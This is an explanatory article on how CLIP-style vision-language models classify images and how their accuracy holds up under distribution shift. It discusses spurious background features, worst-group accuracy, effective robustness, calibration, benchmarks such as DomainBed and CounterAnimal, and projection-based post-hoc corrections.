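# How CLIP-style vision-language models hold up under distribution shift, and whether invariant features help

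## How CLIP classifies images and what distribution shift does to it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks for matching images with text, released by OpenAI in 2021. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into embeddings, lists of several hundred numbers that can be treated as points in space. The encoders are trained to place matching images and captions close together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the models on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet, then had them classify photographs given only the class names. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 object classes, the best model classified 76.2% of the images correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled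 ImageNet photographs. Other groups have since built models with the same design, including OpenCLIP and SigLIP, and the term "CLIP-style model" covers them all.

People use CLIP-style models to classify images as varied as drawings, satellite pictures, and photographs from cameras strapped to trees, often with no further training. Does the models' accuracy hold up when the images differ from their training data? Would it hold up better if the classifier ignored whatever changes from one setting to the next?

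### Training on captions

Training runs through the data in batches of N pairs; for the original models N was 32,768. The encoders produce an embedding for each image and each caption, and the program rescales every embedding to length one. The dot product of two embeddings is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles. Comparing every image with every caption gives an N × N table, with N true pairs on the diagonal and N² − N mismatches elsewhere. For image i the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

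−log [ exp(s · cos(zᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(zᵢ, tⱼ)) ]

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, tⱼ is the embedding of caption j, and s is a positive multiplier learned during training. Radford and colleagues capped s at 100 because larger values made training unstable. The loss is small when the image's own caption scores well above the others. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and training minimises the average of the two losses.

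Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the words of each caption, then switched to matching images with captions because it reached the same ImageNet accuracy with far less computation. Any visual cue that helps pick out the right caption lowers this loss. If captions with the word "cow" mostly come with pictures of meadows, then green in the image helps the model find the caption, and the loss does not distinguish this cue from horns and hooves.

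### The zero-shot rule

To classify, one writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and embeds it. The zero-shot classifier assigns an image to the class whose text has the most similar embedding. "Zero-shot" means that it has had no labelled examples of the task. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

P(c | x) = exp(s · cos(z, t_c)) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(z, tₖ))

where z is the embedding of image x and t_c the embedding of the text for class c.

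Suppose there are two classes, cow and camel, and a photograph of a cow in a meadow has similarity 0.27 with the cow text and 0.24 with the camel text (the numbers are invented). With s = 100, the scores are 27 and 24, and the probability of "cow" is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), about 95%. If the cow is on a beach instead and the similarities become 0.24 and 0.25, the probability of "cow" drops to 1 / (1 + e), about 27%. Changes of at most 0.03 in the similarities have switched the predicted label to "camel". The multiplier s affects only the confidence. Without it, the meadow photograph would still be labelled "cow", but with a probability of 51% instead of 95%.

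Zero-shot accuracy depends on the wording of the text prompts as well as on the model. Radford and colleagues found that putting "a photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare name, partly because single words are rare as captions and partly because some names are ambiguous (ImageNet has classes for both the bird and the machine called a crane). Averaging the text embeddings from 80 different templates added another 3.5 points.

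### Environments, and what changes between them

Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a classifier can often identify cows from the colour of the ground. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) describe a commercial recognition service that labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a photograph of cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

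An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as the farms of one country, one camera location, or one drawing style. In *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write this distribution as Pᵉ(x, y), which describes how often image x occurs with label y in environment e. Distribution shift means that the test data have a different distribution from the reference or training data.

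*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes two environments, one with 80% of its cows on green pasture and one with 90%. If we add an equal number of camels, with 20% on grass in the first environment and 10% in the second, a photograph with green ground shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first and 0.9 in the second. In a third environment, where 30% of the cows and 70% of the camels stand on grass, that probability falls to 0.3, and a classifier that relies on ground color does worse than random guessing. Green ground is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in some environments but not in others. The animal's shape is an invariant feature if a cow-shaped outline is equally likely to belong to a cow in all three environments.

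Whether a feature counts as invariant depends on which environments are compared. If the first two countries had both kept 85% of their cows and 15% of their camels on grass, the ground would have seemed invariant until the third was included. The data must also keep track of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers routinely shuffle examples from all sources together before splitting them into training and test sets, which destroys the record of what varied between sources.

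Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, gathered animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife sightings, and sorted them by background. A CLIP-style model trained on 400 million captioned web images recognised 97.62% of the polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. This drop is probably larger than usual, because Wang and colleagues kept only the classes where the same model's accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. The experiments in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) masked out the backgrounds of these photographs, and a gap between the two groups remained for the CLIP models, so the background does not explain all of the difference. Bears on grass may also differ from bears on snow in posture or distance from the camera.

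Classifying an image correctly under a shift is a different problem from detecting that it belongs to none of the classes. The cow-and-camel classifier will label even a picture of a teapot as one of the two animals. Recognizing that the teapot is neither is called out-of-distribution detection, which is easily confused with "out-of-distribution generalization", the name many papers use for accuracy under shift. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) test the two separately in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*. They measure robustness by accuracy on ImageNet photographs annotated for factors such as pose, background and size. They measure detection by how well a model's score separates ImageNet images from images from five other sources. What follows is about robustness, where the correct label is among the options, as it is for a cow on a beach.

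### Worst-group accuracy

An average over a test set can conceal the dependence on the background, because the photographs that would reveal it are rare. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the classifier f does worst:

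WGA(f) = min over groups g of (1 / |D_g|) · Σ 1[f(x) = y]

D_g is the set of test images in group g, the sum runs over the images x in D_g with their labels y, and 1[·] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, here with invented counts:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 20 | 40% |
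| Camel on sand | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 932 | 93.2% |

The average accuracy is 93.2% and the worst-group accuracy is 40%. If the classifier's accuracy in each group stays the same but the proportions are swapped, so that 450 cows stand on sand and 450 camels on grass, with 50 of each in the usual place, the average falls to 54.8%. No mixture of these four groups can bring it below 40%, because an average can't be lower than its smallest component, which is why Sagawa and colleagues treat the worst group as the worst case. This bound applies only to mixtures of the same groups, so it doesn't cover a cow on snow. Accuracy estimates for small groups are also noisy. With 50 images, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

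Gaps of about this size occur in practice. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that they had pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, compared with 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP's gap is smaller than the ResNet's, but it was also less accurate when bird and background didn't match, even though this CLIP model had never trained on Waterbirds and so could not have learned the pairing from it.

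Newer models can also have high overall accuracy but low worst-group accuracy. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports results for three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0%. Their worst-group accuracies are 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars, a test with two spurious attributes and so eight groups.

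### Linear probes

When a zero-shot classifier fails on the cow at the beach, the image embedding may lack the necessary information, or the text embedding may point in a poor direction. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a frozen encoder's embeddings of labelled examples, helps to tell these causes apart. The zero-shot rule is also a linear classifier, with weights that come from the text encoder, so Radford and colleagues treat the accuracy of a probe trained on plenty of labelled data as a rough ceiling for zero-shot accuracy on the same embeddings. On most of their datasets, the zero-shot classifier scored 10 to 25 points below the probe.

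A probe, however, also learns patterns specific to its training data. Beery and colleagues collected pictures from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras at fixed places in the wild, so each location is an environment with its own background. Their classifier, which predated CLIP, had an error of 19.06% at locations it had trained on and 41.04% at new ones, for the same species in the same region. Song and colleagues ran a similar test with linear probes on CLIP embeddings at four locations. Probes trained on three of the locations averaged 60.2% accuracy at the fourth, while probes trained at the test location averaged 83.0%. So a much better linear rule exists in these embeddings, but training at other locations did not find it. It is less clear how much of the difference has to do with the animals themselves, because a probe trained at the test location can also exploit which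 species pass that camera and where.

### Projection

Changing an image's background can move its embedding about as far as changing the object's class. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, measured this on UrbanCars, where the background can vary while the class of car stays the same. Two images with the same class and background had a mean cosine similarity of 0.630. The mean fell to 0.589 when the backgrounds differed and 0.584 when the classes differed.

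If the background lies along a known direction, one can delete it. Let v be a vector of length one in that direction. The projection of an embedding z is

z′ = z − (z·v)v

The number z·v is how far z extends along v, and the formula subtracts that much. If there are several directions at right angles to one another, it subtracts a term for each.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the first coordinate represent the animal (positive for cow) and the second the ground (positive for grass). Suppose the model has learned from captions to associate cows with grass, so that the cow text has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the camel text (−0.6, −0.8). An image of a cow on sand has the embedding z = (0.6, −0.8). Its similarity is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 with the cow text and +0.28 with the camel text, so the classifier labels it "camel". Let v = (0, 1) be the ground direction. Then z·v = −0.8,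 and removing this component gives z′ = (0.6, 0). Its similarity is 0.36 with the cow text and −0.36 with the camel text, so the classifier now labels the image "cow".

For an image embedding z, the score of a class with text embedding t changes from z·t to z·t − (z·v)(v·t). The correction is large only when the image and text embeddings both have large components along v. It cannot change the ranking of the classes if all their text embeddings have the same component along v.

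The result of the projection depends on the choice of v. Suppose someone estimates the ground direction from photographs in which cows and grass always appear together, and gets v = (0.6, 0.8), which is the same as the cow text embedding. The projection then turns z into (0.768, −0.576), and both classes score zero because it has removed the difference between cow and camel along with the information about the ground.

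### The proposed correction

The proposal is to find the directions of the embedding space that vary with the environment, remove them by projection, and classify with what remains, which its proponents take to be an invariant subspace. Song and colleagues first collect pairs of images or texts that have the same content but differ in something like background or style. They then use these pairs to estimate a linear map that keeps the stable part of the embeddings, and apply the zero-shot rule or a linear probe to the result. This post-hoc correction leaves the weights of both encoders unchanged, so it takes less compute than retraining. It can work only to the extent that the directions found in one set of environments are still the right ones to remove in the next, and that the directions removed for a background such as grass do not also encode the animal being classified.

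## Accuracy on natural-shift test sets

Models that do well on ImageNet usually do well on related test sets too, so a high score on sketches may come from being a better classifier in general rather than from coping better with the change from photographs to sketches. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) separated the two by comparing each model with others that have the same accuracy on the reference set. They tested 204 ImageNet models, all from before CLIP, in 213 test conditions. They call a shift natural if the test images are all unmodified, and synthetic if the images have been altered, for instance by adding noise. Robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak guide to robustness to natural ones.

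### Effective robustness

Each model becomes a point on a chart, with its accuracy on the reference set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the shifted set on the vertical axis. Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the 78 models that had trained on ImageNet in the standard way. The points fall much closer to a line if both axes show the logit of the accuracy a, log(a / (1 − a)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The line is then

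logit β(x) = m · logit(x) + b

where x is the accuracy on the reference set and β(x) is the accuracy to expect on the shifted set. The effective robustness of a model f is its height above this line, in points of accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the reference set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set.

Taori and colleagues imagine a model A that drops from 80% on the reference set to 75% on the shifted set, and a model B that drops from 90% to 76%. Suppose that m = 1 and b = −log 2 (invented values), so that the expected odds of a correct answer halve under the shift. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the line gives 2 to 1, or 66.7%, and model A has an effective robustness of +8.3 points. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, so the line gives 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Model B therefore has an effective robustness of −5.8 points, even though it is slightly more accurate than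 model A on the shifted set.

A model can have a positive ρ and still be less accurate under shift than a standard model. Networks trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors, averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test with neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate under that shift than a ResNet-50 without this training. Their ρ was positive because they had lost even more accuracy on the reference frames, which lowered the accuracy expected of them under shift.

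In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) fitted a line to the accuracies of 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. After they transformed the accuracies with the probit, which is similar to the logit, the fit had an R² of 0.996. In similar experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it.

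Under other shifts, the results don't follow such a line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. When results scatter this widely, a model's height above a fitted line means little. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher reference accuracy do worse under shift.

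Before CLIP, almost nothing researchers tried raised a model's accuracy on shifted test sets above what its ImageNet accuracy predicted. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions in Taori and colleagues' tests had trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, with example gains of only 1.1 to 2.1 points over the prediction. More data did not guarantee a gain, since one network trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below its predicted accuracy.

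### Zero-shot CLIP on variants of ImageNet

CLIP's gains in 2021 were much larger. Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, choosing the pair because both scored 76.2% on ImageNet. Because these reference accuracies are equal, β is the same for both models, and the difference between their shifted accuracies equals the difference in effective robustness, whatever the slope of the line. (This is only approximately true for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which cover only some of the 1,000 classes.) The table's last column gives results from *CLIPood* (2023) for a smaller CLIP model, the ViT-B/16, which most later work on corrections also uses.

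| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | Best CLIP model | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | reference photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, same procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 74.0% |
| ObjectNet | household objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% | – |
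| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | 47.8% |

CLIP's advantage ranges from 6 points on ImageNet-V2 to 74 on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-V2, the smaller CLIP model is less accurate than the ResNet, although its accuracy drops only 5.9 points from ImageNet, compared with 11.9 for the ResNet. The ResNet would be the better choice of the two for classifying ordinary photographs. On sketches and renditions, the smaller CLIP model is much more accurate despite its lower ImageNet score.

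The 74-point difference is the least informative because ImageNet-A contains only labelled web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A ResNet-101 trained on the same data makes many of the same mistakes, so it was bound to score very low. Taori and colleagues saw the effect of this selection in their results. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that level, scores rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

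Accuracy on sketches and renditions is hard to interpret for a different reason. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so drawings are a real shift for a network trained on it. CLIP's training images surely include drawings, cartoons and pictures of toys, so it may have learned to recognise a sketched guitar from other sketched guitars rather than by generalising from photographs. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from accuracy alone. They need to control the training data, as in the experiments that remove training images similar to the test images.

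Effective robustness also depends on the choice of reference set. ImageNet's test photographs come from the same source as the ResNet's training data, but not CLIP's. Only the ResNet is moved away from its training source when the test changes from ImageNet to a shifted set, so one would expect CLIP to lose less accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) used ImageNet as the reference and averaged over the five shifted sets. Sixteen zero-shot CLIP image encoders, trained on several different datasets, had clearly positive effective robustness, and supervised networks of the same designs had none. But the paper also reports a finding by Shi and colleagues (2023), who added YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images, as a second reference. By that measure, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others.

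CLIP's higher accuracy on sketches does not depend on the reference set. But the choice of reference set does affect whether to describe CLIP as losing less accuracy under shift, or as having trained on data that makes ImageNet no more natural a baseline than the sketches.

By 2025 these test sets had become less useful for comparing the best models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report that recent models' scores on ImageNet-era robustness tests are saturating, and that web-scale training data already contain common defects such as blur and compression artefacts. Their new test uses six kinds of distortion chosen to be rare even on the web. These were hard for current models, including general-purpose systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. LAION-C is less affected by prior exposure than the older sets, but its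 shifts are synthetic, so a good score on it does not imply a good score on images from a new camera location.

Recent papers don't always test recent models. *SHED* (2026), which proposes a way to remove style from embeddings, starts from the same ViT-B/16 as *CLIPood*. *AspectCLIP* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains its models from scratch on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned images, with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Results like these help compare methods under equal conditions, but they provide little evidence about the accuracy of the largest current models.

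### DomainBed

Each comparison with an ImageNet variant uses one reference set and one shifted set. DomainBed (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) groups the images of each dataset by environment, or "domain", and leaves out one domain at a time. With four domains, one trains a classifier on three, tests it on the fourth, repeats this until every domain has been the test domain, and averages the four accuracies. A zero-shot classifier skips the training, so its score is its average accuracy over the domains.

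Papers on CLIP mostly use five of the datasets. The table gives the zero-shot accuracies that Song and colleagues report, next to *CLIPood*'s figures for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the other domains.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains | Zero-shot CLIP | Trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 96.1% | 85.5% |
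| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | four older image collections | 82.4% | 77.5% |
| OfficeHome | 15,579 | 65 | art, clipart, product, real world | 71.5% | 66.5% |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 56.8% | 40.9% |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | four camera-trap locations | 34.2% | 46.1% |

The OfficeHome figure of 71.5% is probably too low. *CLIPood* reports 82.0% for zero-shot CLIP, *A Sentence Speaks a Thousand Images* (2023) 82.3% and *SHED* 82.4%, while on the other four datasets all the published figures agree to within about a point. Different prompts might account for the gap. The gap matters for judging corrections, because measuring one against 71.5% instead of the published figures adds more than ten points to its apparent gain.

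Terra Incognita, which contains the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues, is the only one of the five datasets where the trained ResNet-50 beats zero-shot CLIP. The ResNet had an advantage because it was trained on labelled photographs of the same species from three other cameras, but it had the same kind of advantage on the other four datasets and still did worse than CLIP. CLIP's two strongest results are on PACS and VLCS, which contain drawings, paintings and everyday photographs. Such images are common on the web, while grey night-time photographs showing only half an animal are not.

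The averages also hide large differences within each dataset. In *SHED*'s results for zero-shot CLIP, accuracy on Terra Incognita ranges from 23.4% to 51.2% across its four cameras. On DomainNet, accuracy is 83.4% for real photographs, 63.1% for sketches, 47.4% for infographics and 14.2% for Quickdraw's crude doodles. Even on VLCS, where style hardly changes, accuracy ranges from 98.9% on images from Caltech101 to 65.5% on images from LabelMe. Some of that difference may come from the labels, because a street scene with both a car and a person has only one correct label.

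The test sets differ in their number of classes, so these scores don't measure only how far each domain is from CLIP's training data. CLIP recognises 88.3% of the sketches in PACS, which has 7 classes, and 63.1% of those in DomainNet, which has 345. Guessing would be right 0.3% of the time on Quickdraw and 10% of the time on Terra Incognita. Relative to chance, CLIP does better on Quickdraw's doodles, at nearly 50 times chance, than on Terra Incognita's camera-trap images, at between three and four times chance.

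DomainBed was designed to compare training methods, but its results depend heavily on pretraining. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) reports an average accuracy of 28.0% over the five datasets for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, against 73.6% for a CLIP ViT-B/16. The two networks also differ in architecture, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points. CLIP's training data wasn't filtered to remove clipart or paintings, so holding out the clipart domain tests whether further training on other styles helps or hurts accuracy on clipart. It doesn't test whether CLIP can handle a style it has never seen.

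### Pose, background and other visual factors

A sketch differs from a photograph in many ways at once. To find out which kinds of variation cause errors, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation photographs for 16 factors. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, they tested 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models retrained on ImageNet, and 127 other ImageNet models on the ten factors with enough images. They applied the method described above, treating the photographs labelled with a given factor as the shifted set and using accuracy on all of ImageNet-X as the reference.

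Zero-shot CLIP models were above the trend of the other models on six factors: subcategory, colour, shape, texture, and objects that are smaller or larger than usual. They were below it on pose and partial view (where only part of the object is visible), both of which are typical of camera-trap pictures. They followed the trend on background. Lighting and occlusion are not among the ten factors, though partial view is close to occlusion.

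The results show no special advantage for CLIP in handling backgrounds, but they don't show that it ignores them. All the photographs come from ImageNet, where few animals appear against misleading backgrounds. Test sets built around such backgrounds, like Wang and colleagues' polar bears on grass, are harder.

The source of the training data affected these results more than the amount did. CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, did better on shape, and those trained on OpenAI's collection did better on background and pose. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend, so adding data from the same source raised overall accuracy without making the models relatively better at any one factor.

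Tu and colleagues also tested the models on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of correct answers that match the shape rather than the texture. It was 0.575 for one zero-shot CLIP model (a ViT-B/32) and fell to 0.401 after standard fine-tuning on ImageNet. CLIP models generally relied on shape more than the other models did. If shape is the invariant feature, as with the outline of a cow, this is an advantage for CLIP, but more than four in ten of the zero-shot ViT-B/32's correct answers still matched the texture.

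### Calibration

When a model gets a shifted image wrong, it helps if its confidence is low. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. The usual measure sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

This is the expected calibration error. N is the number of test images, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. If a bin holds 100 images, each given 90% confidence, and the model gets 60 of them right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 points. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a classifier that is right on only a third of camera-trap photographs has a calibration error of zero if it gives each answer a confidence of one third.

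Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models are not always well calibrated, contrary to earlier work based mostly on models trained by OpenAI. They measured calibration on ImageNet and six shifted sets, including ImageNet-V2, -R, -A, -Sketch and ObjectNet. CLIP models trained on the 80-million-image subset of LAION were markedly worse calibrated than standard ImageNet models. SigLIP was more robust than CLIP but poorly calibrated. Further training on ImageNet raised accuracy, but it also raised calibration error on every test set.

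Temperature scaling can correct much of the calibration error. It adjusts the softmax multiplier s, which affects a model's confidence but not its predicted class, until the probabilities fit a set of labelled images. Tu and colleagues chose the new value on half of ImageNet's validation set and then tested the models on other data. After scaling, the zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than all the other groups, both on ImageNet and under shift. Their calibration improved even on ImageNet-A, where the other models' did not.

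## Accuracy on test sets built around spurious features

Several test sets deliberately include misleading combinations that are rare in ImageNet's photographs, such as a waterbird on land.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars

The four groups of Waterbirds combine two kinds of bird with two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto these backgrounds, so the new background has no effect on a bird's posture, size or lighting. In ordinary photographs it does, since a duck is usually swimming on a lake but standing on land. However, pasted birds look unnatural, which may cause mistakes in any of the four groups.

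CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, which again makes four groups. Blond men are the rarest group, and models usually do worst on them. Because the photographs are real, other features can vary along with gender. For example, men often have shorter hair than women, so a model may fail to recognize a man's hair as blond just because less of it is visible.

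Researchers have also tried post-hoc corrections on UrbanCars, where each image shows a car and a second object pasted onto a background. The car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The background is a city or the countryside, and the second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, also suggests one or the other. These combinations make eight groups, one of which is pickups in a city next to a traffic light. Sarridis and colleagues wrote text prompts that name the type of car, such as "jeep" or "sedan", because the words "urban" and "country" would also match the backgrounds.

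In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found that zero-shot classification depended less on a dataset's spurious features than linear probes did. In their skin lesion example, the probe relied on background features.

A model can have low worst-group accuracy without using the spurious feature. Suppose a model ignores the background and the second object in UrbanCars images, but its text embeddings favour the "country car" label. It recognises 95% of country cars and only 40% of urban cars in every setting. Its worst-group accuracy is then 40%, although neither spurious feature affects its answers. Comparing groups with the same label avoids this problem. For example, CLIP's 18-point gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land can't come from a general preference for one label.

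### CounterAnimal

The polar bears on snow and grass belong to a test set called CounterAnimal. To build it, Wang and colleagues searched iNaturalist for animals that are also ImageNet classes and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed poor or mislabelled pictures and sorted the rest by hand into 14 kinds of background. Then they ran a zero-shot classifier, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. (In such names the letter gives the model's size and the number gives the width in pixels of the square patches into which it divides an image.)

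For each animal, Wang and colleagues labelled the photographs with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". They dropped the animals with small differences in accuracy, which left 45 animals with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The 27-point fall for polar bears is not extreme, since the model recognised 87.76% of vultures against the sky but 41.84% of those in trees.

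The table shows accuracy averaged over the 45 animals for some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 |
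| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (384 pixels) | DFN-5B | 90.23% | 83.67% | 6.56 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.37 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

The 30-point drop in the first row overstates the typical loss, because Wang and colleagues used that model to choose the groups. ViT-B/32 models trained on three other collections lose 22 to 24 points. Averaging over OpenAI's 80 prompt templates cuts the first model's drop to 23.46 points, and they conclude that their selection had mainly overfitted to the prompt. For a few animals, other models are more accurate on the "hard" background. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M recognised 76% of beavers in water, their "easy" background, and 85% of beavers on grass. Still, all 28 CLIP models in the main comparison were less accurate on the hard groups overall.

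Wang and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, two systems from 2023 that connect a CLIP-style image encoder to a language model. With 20 easily confused classes to choose from, MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 39.7%, and that of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 86.4% to 72.1%. Each kept about 83% of its easy-group accuracy, so MiniGPT-4's smaller drop (8.3 points, compared with 14.3 for CLIP) is not evidence that it relies less on the background.

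### Comparison with ImageNet models

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the spurious features in CounterAnimal. This seems to contradict CLIP's large advantage on sketches and renditions. Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the CLIP objective adds no robustness of its own.

Much of the difference disappears between models with similar accuracy on the easy groups. The ResNet-50 and the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M both score about 81% on those groups, and the ResNet is 2.8 points ahead on the hard groups. ConvNeXt-L and the CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B both score about 89% on the easy groups, and ConvNeXt-L is 1.6 points ahead on the hard ones. In most such pairs, the ImageNet model leads by one to five points. The CLIP model with the smallest drop lost 6.56 points, less than any ImageNet model.

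The remaining lead could come from how the groups were chosen, since they are the backgrounds on which one CLIP model failed. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by saying they wanted to test for the spurious features that CLIP models learn, which older test sets built around ImageNet models could miss. They also repeated the whole procedure using an ImageNet ResNet-50 to choose the groups.

| Model | Drop, groups chosen by CLIP ViT-B/32 | Drop, groups chosen by ResNet-50 |
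|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.18 | 19.71 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 17.59 | 17.11 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 9.39 | 11.82 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 15.37 | 27.74 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 9.99 | 18.42 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.65 | 12.67 |

With the new groups, CLIP models generally do better than ImageNet models of similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their procedure, which finds the weaknesses of whichever kind of model is used to choose the groups. But because the ranking depends on which model is used, CounterAnimal can't establish that ImageNet models are more robust in general.

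Most of the reversal comes from the ImageNet models. Their drops grow by 5 to 12 points when the ResNet-50 is used to choose the groups, while most CLIP models' drops change by less than 5 points. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same photographs, while the CLIP models were trained on several different collections. This may be why the ImageNet models share so many of the ResNet's mistakes.

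A more neutral way to define the groups would be to count how often each background occurs in the training data. As a small check of this kind, Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger collection from the same source as LAION-400M, for 44 of the animals and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches for each. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44. For polar bears, they counted 17 pictures with snow and one with grass. This fits the idea that the models learned these pairings of animal and background from their training data, although many of the counts are very small.

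The search found 23 arctic foxes on snow and 26 on grass, yet the model that chose the groups was 41 points less accurate on grass. Arctic foxes are white in winter and brown or grey in summer, so a fox on grass may look different from a fox on snow even with the background removed. The same is true of the ptarmigan, a bird that also turns white in winter and appears about equally often on both backgrounds in the search results. For these two animals, at least, some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from their change in colour.

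### Causes of the errors

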